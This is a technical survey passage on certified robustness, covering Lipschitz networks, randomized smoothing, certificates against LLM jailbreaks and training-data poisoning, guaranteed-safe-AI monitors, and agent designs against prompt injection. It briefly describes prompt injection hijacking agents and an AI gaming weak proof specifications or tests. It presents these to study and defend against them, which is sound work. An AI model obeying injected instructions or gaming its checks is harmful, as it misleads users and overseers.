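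In a deep network, the product of the layers' bounds soon becomes too large to be useful. Twenty layers that each stretch a change by a factor of up to 2 have a combined bound of more than a million. Ordinary networks can also be steep in practice, meaning that a small change in the input greatly changes the output. Brau and colleagues show a small colour photograph on which a standard 56-layer network gives the correct class a lead of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 is enough to remove that lead. A network with constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture.

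Designers therefore try to give every layer a constant of at most 1, usually by making its weights an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths. The simplest example is a rotation in two dimensions:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}\cos a&-\sin a\\ \sin a&\cos a\end{pmatrix}.$$

Gradient descent adjusts the number $a$, not the four entries of the table, so $W$ cannot stretch anything, whatever the value of $a$. For larger layers, one option is to adjust a free table of numbers $\theta$ and use $W=\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$, which is always orthogonal. Another is to change the update rule so that each step moves along the set of orthogonal matrices. Some designers instead add a term to the loss that penalizes non-orthogonal weights, which brings the layers close to a constant of 1 but doesn't guarantee it.

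Plain ReLUs don't suit these networks well because they set negative numbers to zero, which loses part of the signal, so designers often use functions that sort pairs of numbers or take absolute values. Networks of this kind can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, at least when distance is measured as the largest change to any input. So the constraint doesn't obviously rule out high accuracy, although fitting data smoothly may take many more parameters, as a later section explains.

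In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built the largest networks of this type so far, with up to 2 billion parameters. Convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, had been a bottleneck. They prove that a one-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves all lengths only if all it does is shift the picture and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with a step that rotates the features at each position, shifts some of them by one pixel, and rotates them back.

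Transformers are harder to treat this way because standard attention, which multiplies input-dependent quantities together, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

A wrong value of $L$ makes every certificate unreliable. The power method, a popular way to calculate the spectral norm, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and too large a certified radius. Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in the reference code for one well-known certifier. Brau and colleagues recount that the code declared 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits robust at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on an even larger share. LipNeXt has a milder version of the problem. It approximates the matrix exponential during training, corrects the accumulated error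 once per pass through the data, and uses low-precision arithmetic throughout, so its guarantee depends on how closely the final weights and the running program match the theory.

### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing leaves the network alone and puts a wrapper around it. The wrapper makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. If $c$ is the original classifier, the smoothed one is

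$$s(x)=\arg\max_k\;\Pr[c(x+\delta)=k],\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose the winning class has probability $p$ at $x$. Moving $x$ slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much. The worst possible classifier for this purpose has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. After a move of length $r$, the winner's probability is then still at least

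$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The winner keeps a majority as long as this exceeds one half, so the certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved this guarantee and showed that it is tight. The paper's fuller formula, $R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$, also uses the runner-up's probability $p_B$. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that this can help when no class has a majority. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.4$ and $p_B=0.1$, the simple formula gives no guarantee, while the fuller one gives a radius of about 0.26.

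Smoothing certifies the full true radius on the small example. The network $g$ predicts the positive class whenever $x$ is above −1. At $x=1$ with $\sigma=0.5$, that boundary is four standard deviations away, so $p=\Phi(4)\approx0.99997$ and $R=0.5\times4=2$.

In practice nobody knows $p$ exactly. The wrapper estimates it by sampling, and to be safe it uses a lower confidence limit. Suppose it draws 100,000 noisy copies and all of them agree. At 99.9% confidence, the lower limit is the value of $p$ for which such a unanimous result would have a probability of just 0.001:

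$$p=0.001^{1/100{,}000}\approx0.99993,\qquad R\approx0.5\times3.81\approx1.91.$$

No input can get a larger certified radius than this with the same settings, however far it is from the decision boundary. For $g$ itself, about three noisy copies in 100,000 would land on the wrong side of the boundary, which typically lowers the certified radius to about 1.83. The radius grows very slowly with more samples. To certify a radius of 3 at $\sigma=0.5$, the wrapper would need about 7 billion samples, all with the same label.

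A larger $\sigma$ raises the limit, but it also makes the picture harder to classify. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, noise of $\sigma=0.5$ has a standard deviation of half the range. Most networks can't classify pictures this noisy, so their votes scatter and the radius shrinks. Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by training the network on noisy pictures. More recent systems pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, and give the cleaned picture to an ordinary classifier. The theorem applies to the diffusion model and the classifier as a single base classifier, so anyone can combine existing networks without proving anything about either.

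Cleaning isn't perfect, though, and the cleaned pictures differ from those the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise that causes especially bad cleaning errors and trained the classifier on the resulting pictures.

At this confidence level, each certification has up to a 0.1% chance of giving a radius that is too large. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable where certificates must be absolute, and that greater confidence would require many more samples. The second argument is weak when the vote is nearly unanimous. If all 100,000 samples agree, cutting the chance of error from 0.1% to 0.0001% lowers the radius only from 1.91 to 1.82.

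The computing time is a more serious drawback. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 test pictures of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor with up to 100,000 samples per picture, or nearly two minutes for each one. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cuts the time by almost a factor of ten by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network. That is still slower than a Lipschitz-bounded network, which needs only one run per picture.

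### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives some of the strongest recent results. The interval-training figures come from Kaulen and colleagues, the Lipschitz figures from Hu and colleagues, and the smoothing figures from Hedayatnia and colleagues. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Allowed change | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
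|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per pixel value | MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | interval training | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | length 36/255 (0.14) | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | length 108/255 (0.42) | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | length 0.5 | smoothing | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | length 1 | smoothing | 75.2% | 46.6% |
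| ImageNet | length 36/255 (0.14) | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | length 1 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | length 0.5 | smoothing | 79% | 74% |
| ImageNet | length 1 | smoothing | 79% | 64% |

The 81.7% and the 35.4% come from very different tasks. Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8/255 can produce a change with a total length of 1.74, about twelve times the 0.14 in the third row. A change of length 0.14 could alter a single number by 36 brightness steps, but spread evenly over the picture, it alters each number by only about two thirds of a step. All of these radii are far smaller than the change caused by different lighting or a different camera angle.

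Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the accuracy any verifier could certify, and the two are often close in networks built for certification. The original MTL-IBP network was certified on 63.2% of CIFAR-10 test pictures at 2/255. A network that Kaulen and colleagues retrained with the same settings withstood attack on 68.8%. At 8/255 the corresponding figures are 35.4% and 38.1%. Better verifiers could therefore add only a few percentage points to the certified accuracy of these networks.

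Networks that nobody can certify do far better under attack. Brau and colleagues cite a record accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, which Bartoldson and colleagues reached by adversarial training on 300 million generated images. That is about twice the interval-trained network's accuracy under attack, so most of the gap at this radius must come from the network, not from weak proofs. Some of it reflects the much greater amount of data and computation. The rest presumably comes from making the network easy to verify, but the figures don't show how large each part is. Lipschitz-based designs do better than interval training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, according to De Palma, but they don't close this gap.

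The loss in ordinary accuracy has shrunk unevenly. For Lipschitz-bounded networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, Hu and colleagues list a 2021 design with 74.6% ordinary and 61.4% certified accuracy. Without extra data, LipNeXt reaches 85.0% ordinary and 73.2% certified accuracy, and with generated images and twice as many parameters it reaches the figures in the table. Certified accuracy has stayed 11 to 13 points below ordinary accuracy throughout, so most of the progress has come from better classifiers.

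On ImageNet, certified accuracy under smoothing at a radius of 0.5 has risen from 49% in 2019 to 74%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that a large classifier of the kind these systems wrap gets 88.6% of ordinary pictures right on its own, so the loss of accuracy is still noticeable. LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy at a radius of 1 is much lower, at 41%, about half that of a smoothed classifier. LipNeXt improves with size, though, and on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%.

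Interval training has barely improved at a radius of 8/255. A 2021 version of the basic method certified 35.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures with an ordinary accuracy of 48.9%, close to the 2026 figures. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, and that many reported gains came from comparing new methods with poorly tuned older ones.

### How evaluation choices affect the figures

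The choice of verifier can greatly change the share of predictions certified. CROWN alone certified 51.4% of pictures for the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, and a complete verifier raised that to 63.2%. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, report a more extreme case with a small network for handwritten digits. Attacks showed that at most 48% of its predictions could be robust. A fast verifier certified 14%, a slower one 22%, and the two in succession 36%. The slower verifier should in principle have certified every prediction that the fast one did, but its calculations often failed to finish.

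Researchers also routinely choose training settings based on test-set results. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their figures comparable with earlier work, then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate data for tuning and almost always got worse results. The interval-training figures in the table are therefore somewhat too high as estimates of performance on new pictures.

The smoothing results come from small samples because certification is slow. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 500 pictures from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. With 100 pictures, the 74% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The best earlier version of the method certified 68%, so on that evidence alone their lead could easily be chance, although they also report gains at every other radius.

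A row of smoothing results may combine several classifiers, so a buyer who wants one classifier for all radii can't simply pick the best number at each radius. In the ImageNet results of Hedayatnia and colleagues, ordinary accuracy is 79% for radii up to 1.5 and 68% from 2 upwards, because the larger radii need more noise. No single noise level works well at both small and large radii, so *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses the level separately for each input.

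Many papers on smoothing report the average certified radius, which counts misclassified inputs as zero. This average can mislead more badly. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can make it arbitrarily large. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10. Its votes are unanimous, so with 100,000 samples its certified radius on those pictures is 3.81 times $\sigma$, and raising $\sigma$ raises the average without limit. Sun and colleagues also reached a record average on CIFAR-10 with strategies such as discarding hard training examples, which left the network less robust on those examples.

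### What training still decides

The opening section noted that a guarantee before training seems to need a theory of training unless the architecture rules out bad weights, as orthogonal layers do. With these layers, a designer can prove before collecting any pictures that no change to the input will produce a larger change in the scores, whatever the data and however gradient descent behaves. Smoothing offers something similar, because its theorem holds for any base classifier. In suitable units, it also gives a Lipschitz guarantee, since $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change by at most $1/\sigma$ for each unit of distance, and the engineer chooses $\sigma$.

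These guarantees concern sensitivity, and an insensitive network can still be useless. An untrained LipNeXt with random weights would have valid certificates, but nearly all of them would cover a tiny radius or certify an arbitrary answer. Training has to give the correct classes large leads. A common method for Lipschitz-bounded networks is to subtract $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$ from the correct class's score before computing the loss, which keeps the loss high until the lead is large enough to certify a radius of $\varepsilon$.

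No one can yet derive from a network's design how often this will work. Hu and colleagues learned that a 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of ImageNet by training it and counting the images it certified. Experiments have shown some trends, such as Prach and Lampert's finding, reported by Brau and colleagues, that doubling the training data for CIFAR-10 adds about 5% to certified accuracy. But this trend was fitted to past training runs and isn't guaranteed to hold for the next one.

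An operator could reject any prediction whose radius is too small. On ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, this would discard more than a quarter of LipNeXt's correct answers, since 57.0% of its predictions are correct but only 41.2% are both correct and certified. Some wrong answers would still be accepted because their radius is large enough. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so two networks with the same score could differ widely in how many of their wrong answers are certified.

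## Can guarantees be extended to language models and agents?

Researchers have extended certificates to language models, but each certificate covers only a narrow kind of change or a narrow definition of harm. Certificates for pictures rely on an agreed measure of distance between inputs and a formula for an acceptable answer, and text lacks both. Changing "now" to "not" in "the drug is now safe" alters one letter but reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording can leave the meaning unchanged. A picture classifier only has to keep the right label, but a chatbot can give many good answers to the same question, and whether an answer is harmful depends on what it means and what the reader does with it.

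### Counting edits

The simplest substitute for distance is Levenshtein distance, the number of character replacements, insertions or deletions needed to turn one text into another (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) built text classifiers whose scores can change only by a limited amount with each edit. As with Lipschitz-bounded picture classifiers, the top class's lead over the runner-up then gives the radius in a single run. On AG-News, a collection of news articles in four topics, they certified 38.80% of articles against one edit and 13.93% against two. A classifier that always named the same topic would score 25% at any number of edits. The certified models were also small convolutional networks that classify text rather than generate it.

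For larger models, most certified defences adapt randomized smoothing. Gaussian noise cannot be added to a word, so these defences randomly delete, replace or hide parts of the prompt, then use a vote to decide something simple, such as whether to refuse the request. They usually aim to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse.

Hiding words makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a prompt has 100 words and each copy shows the model a random 70 of them. If an attacker changes one word, 70% of the copies contain it, and in the worst case all of those copies vote the attacker's way. To certify even one changed word, the wrapper has to hide more than half of the prompt. In general, if each copy shows $k$ of $N$ words and the attacker changes $r$, the share of copies that miss every change is

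$$\rho=\binom{N-r}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

With two possible verdicts, the winner is safe if its share of the votes is above $\tfrac32-\rho$. Showing 10 words out of 100 can therefore certify the verdict against up to six changed words if the vote is almost unanimous.

A model that sees only a tenth of a prompt is not much use, though. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, on MMLU, an exam with four options per question. It scored 68.3% with 90% of the words visible, 65.8% with half and 34.2% with a tenth. They also report certificates for prompts with 70% of the words visible, but their theorem requires a smaller lead in the vote than the one derived in their proof, and the correct condition rules those certificates out.

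Other methods need assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, which changes random characters, assumes that a jailbreak stops working once enough of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this assumption with a probability estimated from data, which is more plausible but limits the guarantee to attacks that behave like the ones in the data. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies predictions against synonym substitution. It discards noisy copies whose meaning has drifted, which gives tighter bounds with less computation than earlier methods. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives only an average-case guarantee, for random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning.

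### A bound for every prompt

A jailbreak doesn't have to resemble any ordinary prompt, so protection against small edits has limited value. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers a guarantee that covers every possible prompt, however different it is from an ordinary one. The method, VALID, is meant for systems with a narrow task, such as a medical chatbot that should not help with tax fraud.

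VALID uses two models. A capable model $L$ reads the prompt $x$ and proposes an answer $y$. A small guide model $G$, trained only on text from the permitted subject, then calculates how probable that answer is without seeing the prompt. The system releases an answer of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) only if

$$\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)}\le kN,$$

where the engineer chooses $k$. If the answer fails the test, the system tries again, up to $T$ times, and then declines to reply.

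The guarantee follows in two steps. On any one attempt, the chance of proposing $y$ is $L(y\mid x)$, and the system can release $y$ only when that chance is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. With $T$ attempts, the probability that the whole system $M$ gives this answer is at most

$$M(y\mid x)\le T\,2^{kN}\,G(y).$$

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so an attacker can't raise the bound by rewording the prompt. If the guide gives each token of a ten-token forbidden answer a probability of 0.01, then with $k=2$ and one attempt, the bound is $(4\times0.01)^{10}$, or about $10^{-14}$, for any prompt.

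Emde and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B and a guide about a fortieth of its size. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the unrestricted model scored 73.4%. With a bound of $10^{-5}$ on the probability of each out-of-subject answer in a test collection, the score fell to 66.7% because the system also rejected some correct answers. With a bound of $10^{-10}$, it fell to 47.7%. A service that handles ten requests a second would need a bound of about $3\times10^{-9}$ to limit one particular answer to once a year.

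Each bound covers only one particular answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, and a harmful message can take a vast number of forms. Bounding the chance of any harmful answer would require adding up the bounds for all of them, which Emde and colleagues acknowledge is intractable, so they check a finite sample instead. The guide also captures meaning poorly. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns and a bad one to a question about showers, but the guide's input is the same three words both times. The guide can keep a chatbot on its subject, but it probably can't distinguish good medical advice from its opposite.

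### Changes to the training data

An attacker can also tamper with the examples a model learns from. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) certify text against this in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They divide the training data into separate shards, train one model on each, and let the models vote on every token. A changed example affects only the model trained on its shard, so changing $k$ examples can alter at most $k$ votes.

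Suppose 100 models choose the recipient of a payment, and 61 vote for Ann, 29 for Bob and 10 for Carl. Moving 15 votes from Ann to Bob leaves Ann ahead by 46 to 44, so 15 changes to the data cannot alter the result. To make Carl the winner, an attacker would have to move 26 votes. Ghitu and Wicker use "stability" for a guarantee that the result stays the same, and "validity" for a guarantee that it is not a particular harmful answer. Validity is often more useful for text, because many answers are harmless and only a few need to be ruled out.

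Longer outputs are harder to certify because each token influences the next. Ghitu and Wicker certified that an agent's tool calls (its commands to other software) would stay valid if up to 0.5% of the dataset were changed. For models trained on human preferences, they certified that the first eight tokens would stay the same. In tests with actual attacks, voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%, but it requires running many models for every token.

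This certificate covers what would have happened if the developers had trained on different data. It still requires no theory of training, because it allows for the worst model that training on a changed shard could produce. It does assume that retraining on an unchanged shard would produce the same model.

### The specification problem

None of these methods defines harm. They count edits, measure resemblance to a body of text, or rule out phrases that somebody has listed. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, come closer, but they do so by handing the definition to another network. While a language model writes, a guard model scores each claim, and the system goes back and rewrites any claim that looks unsafe. The risk of an answer is defined as

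$$R_G(x,y)=1-G(\text{safe}\mid x,y),$$

where $G$ is now the guard's estimated probability that the answer is safe. Kang and colleagues run the system on a set of sample prompts and calculate an upper limit on the risk. If the guard gives all of 1,000 answers a risk of zero, the limit at 95% confidence is $1-0.05^{1/1000}$, or about 0.3%.

That figure holds for prompts like the samples, and an attacker's prompts may be very different. More fundamentally, it only bounds how often the guard would flag a response. If the guard classifies dangerous advice as safe, users can receive that advice even when the bound is low.

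A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, and nobody knows how to write one for open-ended language. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the world, so a formal version of the rule would need a very detailed world model. A rule against advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would need a reliable way to identify a network's beliefs. A measurable stand-in for harm may work well until someone optimises against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

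### Proving the system instead of the network

Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving guarantees about the whole system around a network instead of the network itself. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model predicts, or at least bounds the probability of failure under that assumption.

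A car approaching a stationary obstacle makes a simple example. Let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle, $v$ the speed and $b$ the deceleration under full braking. The specification is that the car must not hit the obstacle. The world model is the ordinary physics of motion, by which the car needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. The car is therefore in a safe state whenever

$$d\ge\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

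Every $\tau$ seconds, a neural network proposes an acceleration $a$, perhaps on the basis of camera images that no verifier could handle. A short monitoring program calculates where that would leave the car:

$$v'=v+a\tau,\qquad d'=d-v\tau-\tfrac12a\tau^2.$$

If the new state is also safe, the car follows the proposal. If not, a backup controller brakes fully.

With $b=5$ metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second with 65 metres to go needs 40 metres to stop. The network proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared for one second. The car would then be travelling at 22 metres per second with 44 metres left, but it would need 48.4 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects the proposal and the car brakes. Holding a steady speed for that second would have left 45 metres, and the car would have needed only 40 to stop, so the monitor would have allowed it.

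The proof is by induction. From a safe state, an approved action leads to another safe state, and full braking uses only the distance already set aside for it, so a car that starts in a safe state never hits the obstacle. The proof treats the network only as a source of values for $a$, so it doesn't depend on what the weights do or how training produced them. The hardness results for network verification don't apply to the monitor either, because it checks one proposed action at a time instead of every output the network could produce. Training still affects how well the car drives, because a badly trained network would make it brake constantly.

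In *Safeguarded AI*, a British research plan from May 2026, Ammann describes the same arrangement of main controller, monitor and backup for industrial systems. The difficult part is finding a quantity like $d-v^2/2b$ that stays above zero as long as the system is safe. Nobody could write one down by hand for an electricity grid. Ammann suggests training a second network to represent it and then proving that this network has the required properties, since checking such a certificate is much easier than finding it. This again requires verifying a network, but one that engineers can keep small.

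### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Ammann's plan belongs to a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out the original version. Advanced AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for the proofs, and train controllers that are easy to verify. The resulting "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. Each of the programme's three parts was meant to answer one objection: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that a provably safe system couldn't compete, or that nobody would adopt it. Dalrymple hoped to finish with a working system in a field such as grid balancing, supply chains or clinical trials.

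ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it halted the machine-learning part while it was still choosing a team. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications, although existing projects will run to their scheduled end. Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had come to look less likely.

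The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. Their targets range from programs that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A further call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, and the programme ends in late 2027. ARIA has in effect moved from proving that AI controllers are safe to using AI to prove that ordinary software is correct. This goal is more achievable, but verifying the software around a language model, such as a firewall, doesn't make the model itself more predictable.

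### What AI changes about the cost of proof

Formally verified software works, but verifying it has taken a lot of work. The 2009 proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. Ammann notes that verified components, including seL4, later withstood sustained attack by expert testers in a US military research programme, even aboard a crewed helicopter. But the effort needed for a proof has scaled poorly with the size of the system.

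AI can reduce this work by searching for the proofs. A small trusted program then checks each proof, as with the checkable proofs that some network verifiers write out, so nobody has to trust the AI. Dalrymple points out that this makes proofs a better target for AI training than software tests, which a model can learn to pass without solving the problem. AI systems already write machine-checked proofs of difficult mathematics. ARIA's eight projects are meant to test how much work they save on large, messy software.

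Deciding what to prove hasn't become easier in the same way. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and an AI rewarded for finding proofs has an incentive to write that program. As Ammann puts it, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, so people have to read those carefully even if they never look at the proofs. ARIA funds tools to help them, for instance by showing odd cases that a specification allows.

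### Wrong models and missing specifications

The car's guarantee fails on a wet road. If the brakes slow the car by only 3 metres per second squared instead of 5, a car travelling at 20 metres per second 45 metres from the obstacle will hit it at about 11 metres per second, even though the monitor classified that state as safe. Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that the world is too complex for any model to avoid such errors.

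Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. The car's designers could assume the worst braking they think possible, which would make the car drive more slowly. If the model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over $n$ steps still holds with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. This is correct, but the model has to be very accurate. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the lower bound for 1,000 steps is only 37%, and raising it to 99% requires an $\epsilon$ of about one in 100,000. Somebody also has to estimate $\epsilon$, presumably from past data, which brings back the problem of distribution shift.

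They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. That seems right, but such a model might exist only inside another network that nobody can inspect, and the proof requires one that people can audit. (Scientist AI, a proposal for learning such models, tries to close this gap and is covered in a later section.) Their most persuasive reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and with a world model those assumptions are at least written down. A monitor can then compare them with sensor readings, and the car could slow down when its brakes underperform.

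People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving safety for every behaviour in some broad set instead of predicting what people will do. For a car, the set might include a pedestrian stepping out in any direction at up to running speed. The right set is much less clear for a chatbot, whose users can act on its advice in any way they like.

The reply to the problem of specifications that nobody can write is to start with the kinds engineers already write, such as that a robot must avoid collisions or that a medical device must stay within a safe range. For vaguer concepts, such as "a person is injured", Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing the overall rule in logic and using neural networks to recognise the concepts in it. But a network that recognises injuries can have adversarial examples too, and a proof that relies on it is no more trustworthy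 than the network. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that if the whole specification is learned from human judgements, even unlimited data usually fits several different sets of preferences.

### Outputs that nobody can check

Much of what people want from language models, such as a summary or a business plan, has no property that a program could usefully check, but an engineer can still limit what the output can cause. This matters most for agents, which read web pages and emails and then take actions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material and the agent obeys them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends building agents so that untrusted text they have read cannot trigger any consequential action.

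An assistant that reads its owner's email and can make payments could use a separate model for each task. One model summarises the emails but has no access to tools. The other plans the payments but receives only the owner's instructions. An email can't start a payment, however it is worded, because there is no path from the email to the payment tool. Nobody has to detect the attack or define what a malicious email looks like.

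*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a theorem based on this idea. It presents a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label showing where it came from, and each step of the computation passes the labels on. The theorem is a form of noninterference. Roughly, if two runs start with the same trusted inputs, the trusted results have the same probabilities in both, whatever the untrusted inputs contain. The theorem doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. A computer has checked the proof, and the verified interpreter also calls the language model, so the guarantee applies to every agent that runs on it.

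The model can still write a false summary, and if the owner believes it and orders a payment, the money is lost even though the theorem holds. The separation also prevents useful behaviour, such as paying an invoice because an email asks for it. To allow this, the owner has to let emails influence the payment tool, and the guarantee then covers only what the remaining rules forbid, such as payments above a fixed limit.

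## What does statistical learning theory promise about new inputs?

Statistical learning theory can give an upper bound on how often a network will fail on new inputs, as long as they come from the same source as the examples used to calculate the bound. A certificate, by contrast, covers one known input and those close to it. Because the bound applies to an average over inputs, the network may still have rare failures that an attacker can search for.

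### The held-out test set

The simplest guarantee of this kind needs no theory of training and no access to the weights. Engineers set aside $n$ examples, train the network without them, and then count its mistakes on them. Let $\hat R$ be the measured error and $R$ the true error, meaning the share of mistakes the network would make on an endless supply of examples from the same source. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities,

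$$R\le\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the margin is about 0.015. If the network gets 5% of the test examples wrong, its true error is below about 6.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

The limit on the failure rate is tighter when the system passes every test. A system with failure rate $p$ passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%.

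The same arithmetic applies to certificates. If a method classifies correctly and certifies 64.5% of 10,000 test pictures, it should do the same for at least 63% of new pictures from the same source. This holds only if nobody used the test pictures to choose the training settings, but researchers in this field routinely do so, as an earlier section noted. If they keep the network that scores best on the test pictures out of $K$ networks, $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the formula becomes $\ln(K/\delta)$, because each network could have scored well by luck. With 1,000 networks, the margin grows from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points.

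Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million tests without a failure. A service that handles ten requests a second could pass 10,000 tests and still fail about 260 times a day.

Chosen inputs are worse, because an attacker who finds one failing input can submit it again and again. Distribution shift can also raise the error rate, even without an attacker. Suppose 1% of a driving system's test pictures show snow, and the system gets all of the snow pictures and 1% of the others wrong. Its measured error is about 2%. In a winter when half the pictures show snow, its error will be about 50%.

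### Bounds from the training data

Setting examples aside for testing leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when labelled data are scarce, and a test score doesn't show why a network works on new inputs. Theorists have therefore tried to derive bounds from the training examples. The formula above doesn't apply directly to those examples, because training selected the network for its good score on them.

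The classical solution treats training as an extreme case of keeping the best of $K$ networks, with $K$ replaced by the number $N$ of functions that the architecture can represent. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of them satisfies

$$R\le\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is called uniform convergence. The measured error is close to the true error for all the functions at once, so it doesn't matter how gradient descent chooses among them. The result belongs to a framework called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". "Probably" refers to the confidence $1-\delta$, and "approximately" to the margin of error.

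$\ln N$ measures the capacity of the architecture, and it is very large for neural networks. A network with a million parameters of 16 bits each can represent up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ functions, so $\ln N$ is about 11 million. With 50,000 training examples, the margin is about 1,050 percentage points. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the margin to five percentage points would take about 2.2 billion examples.

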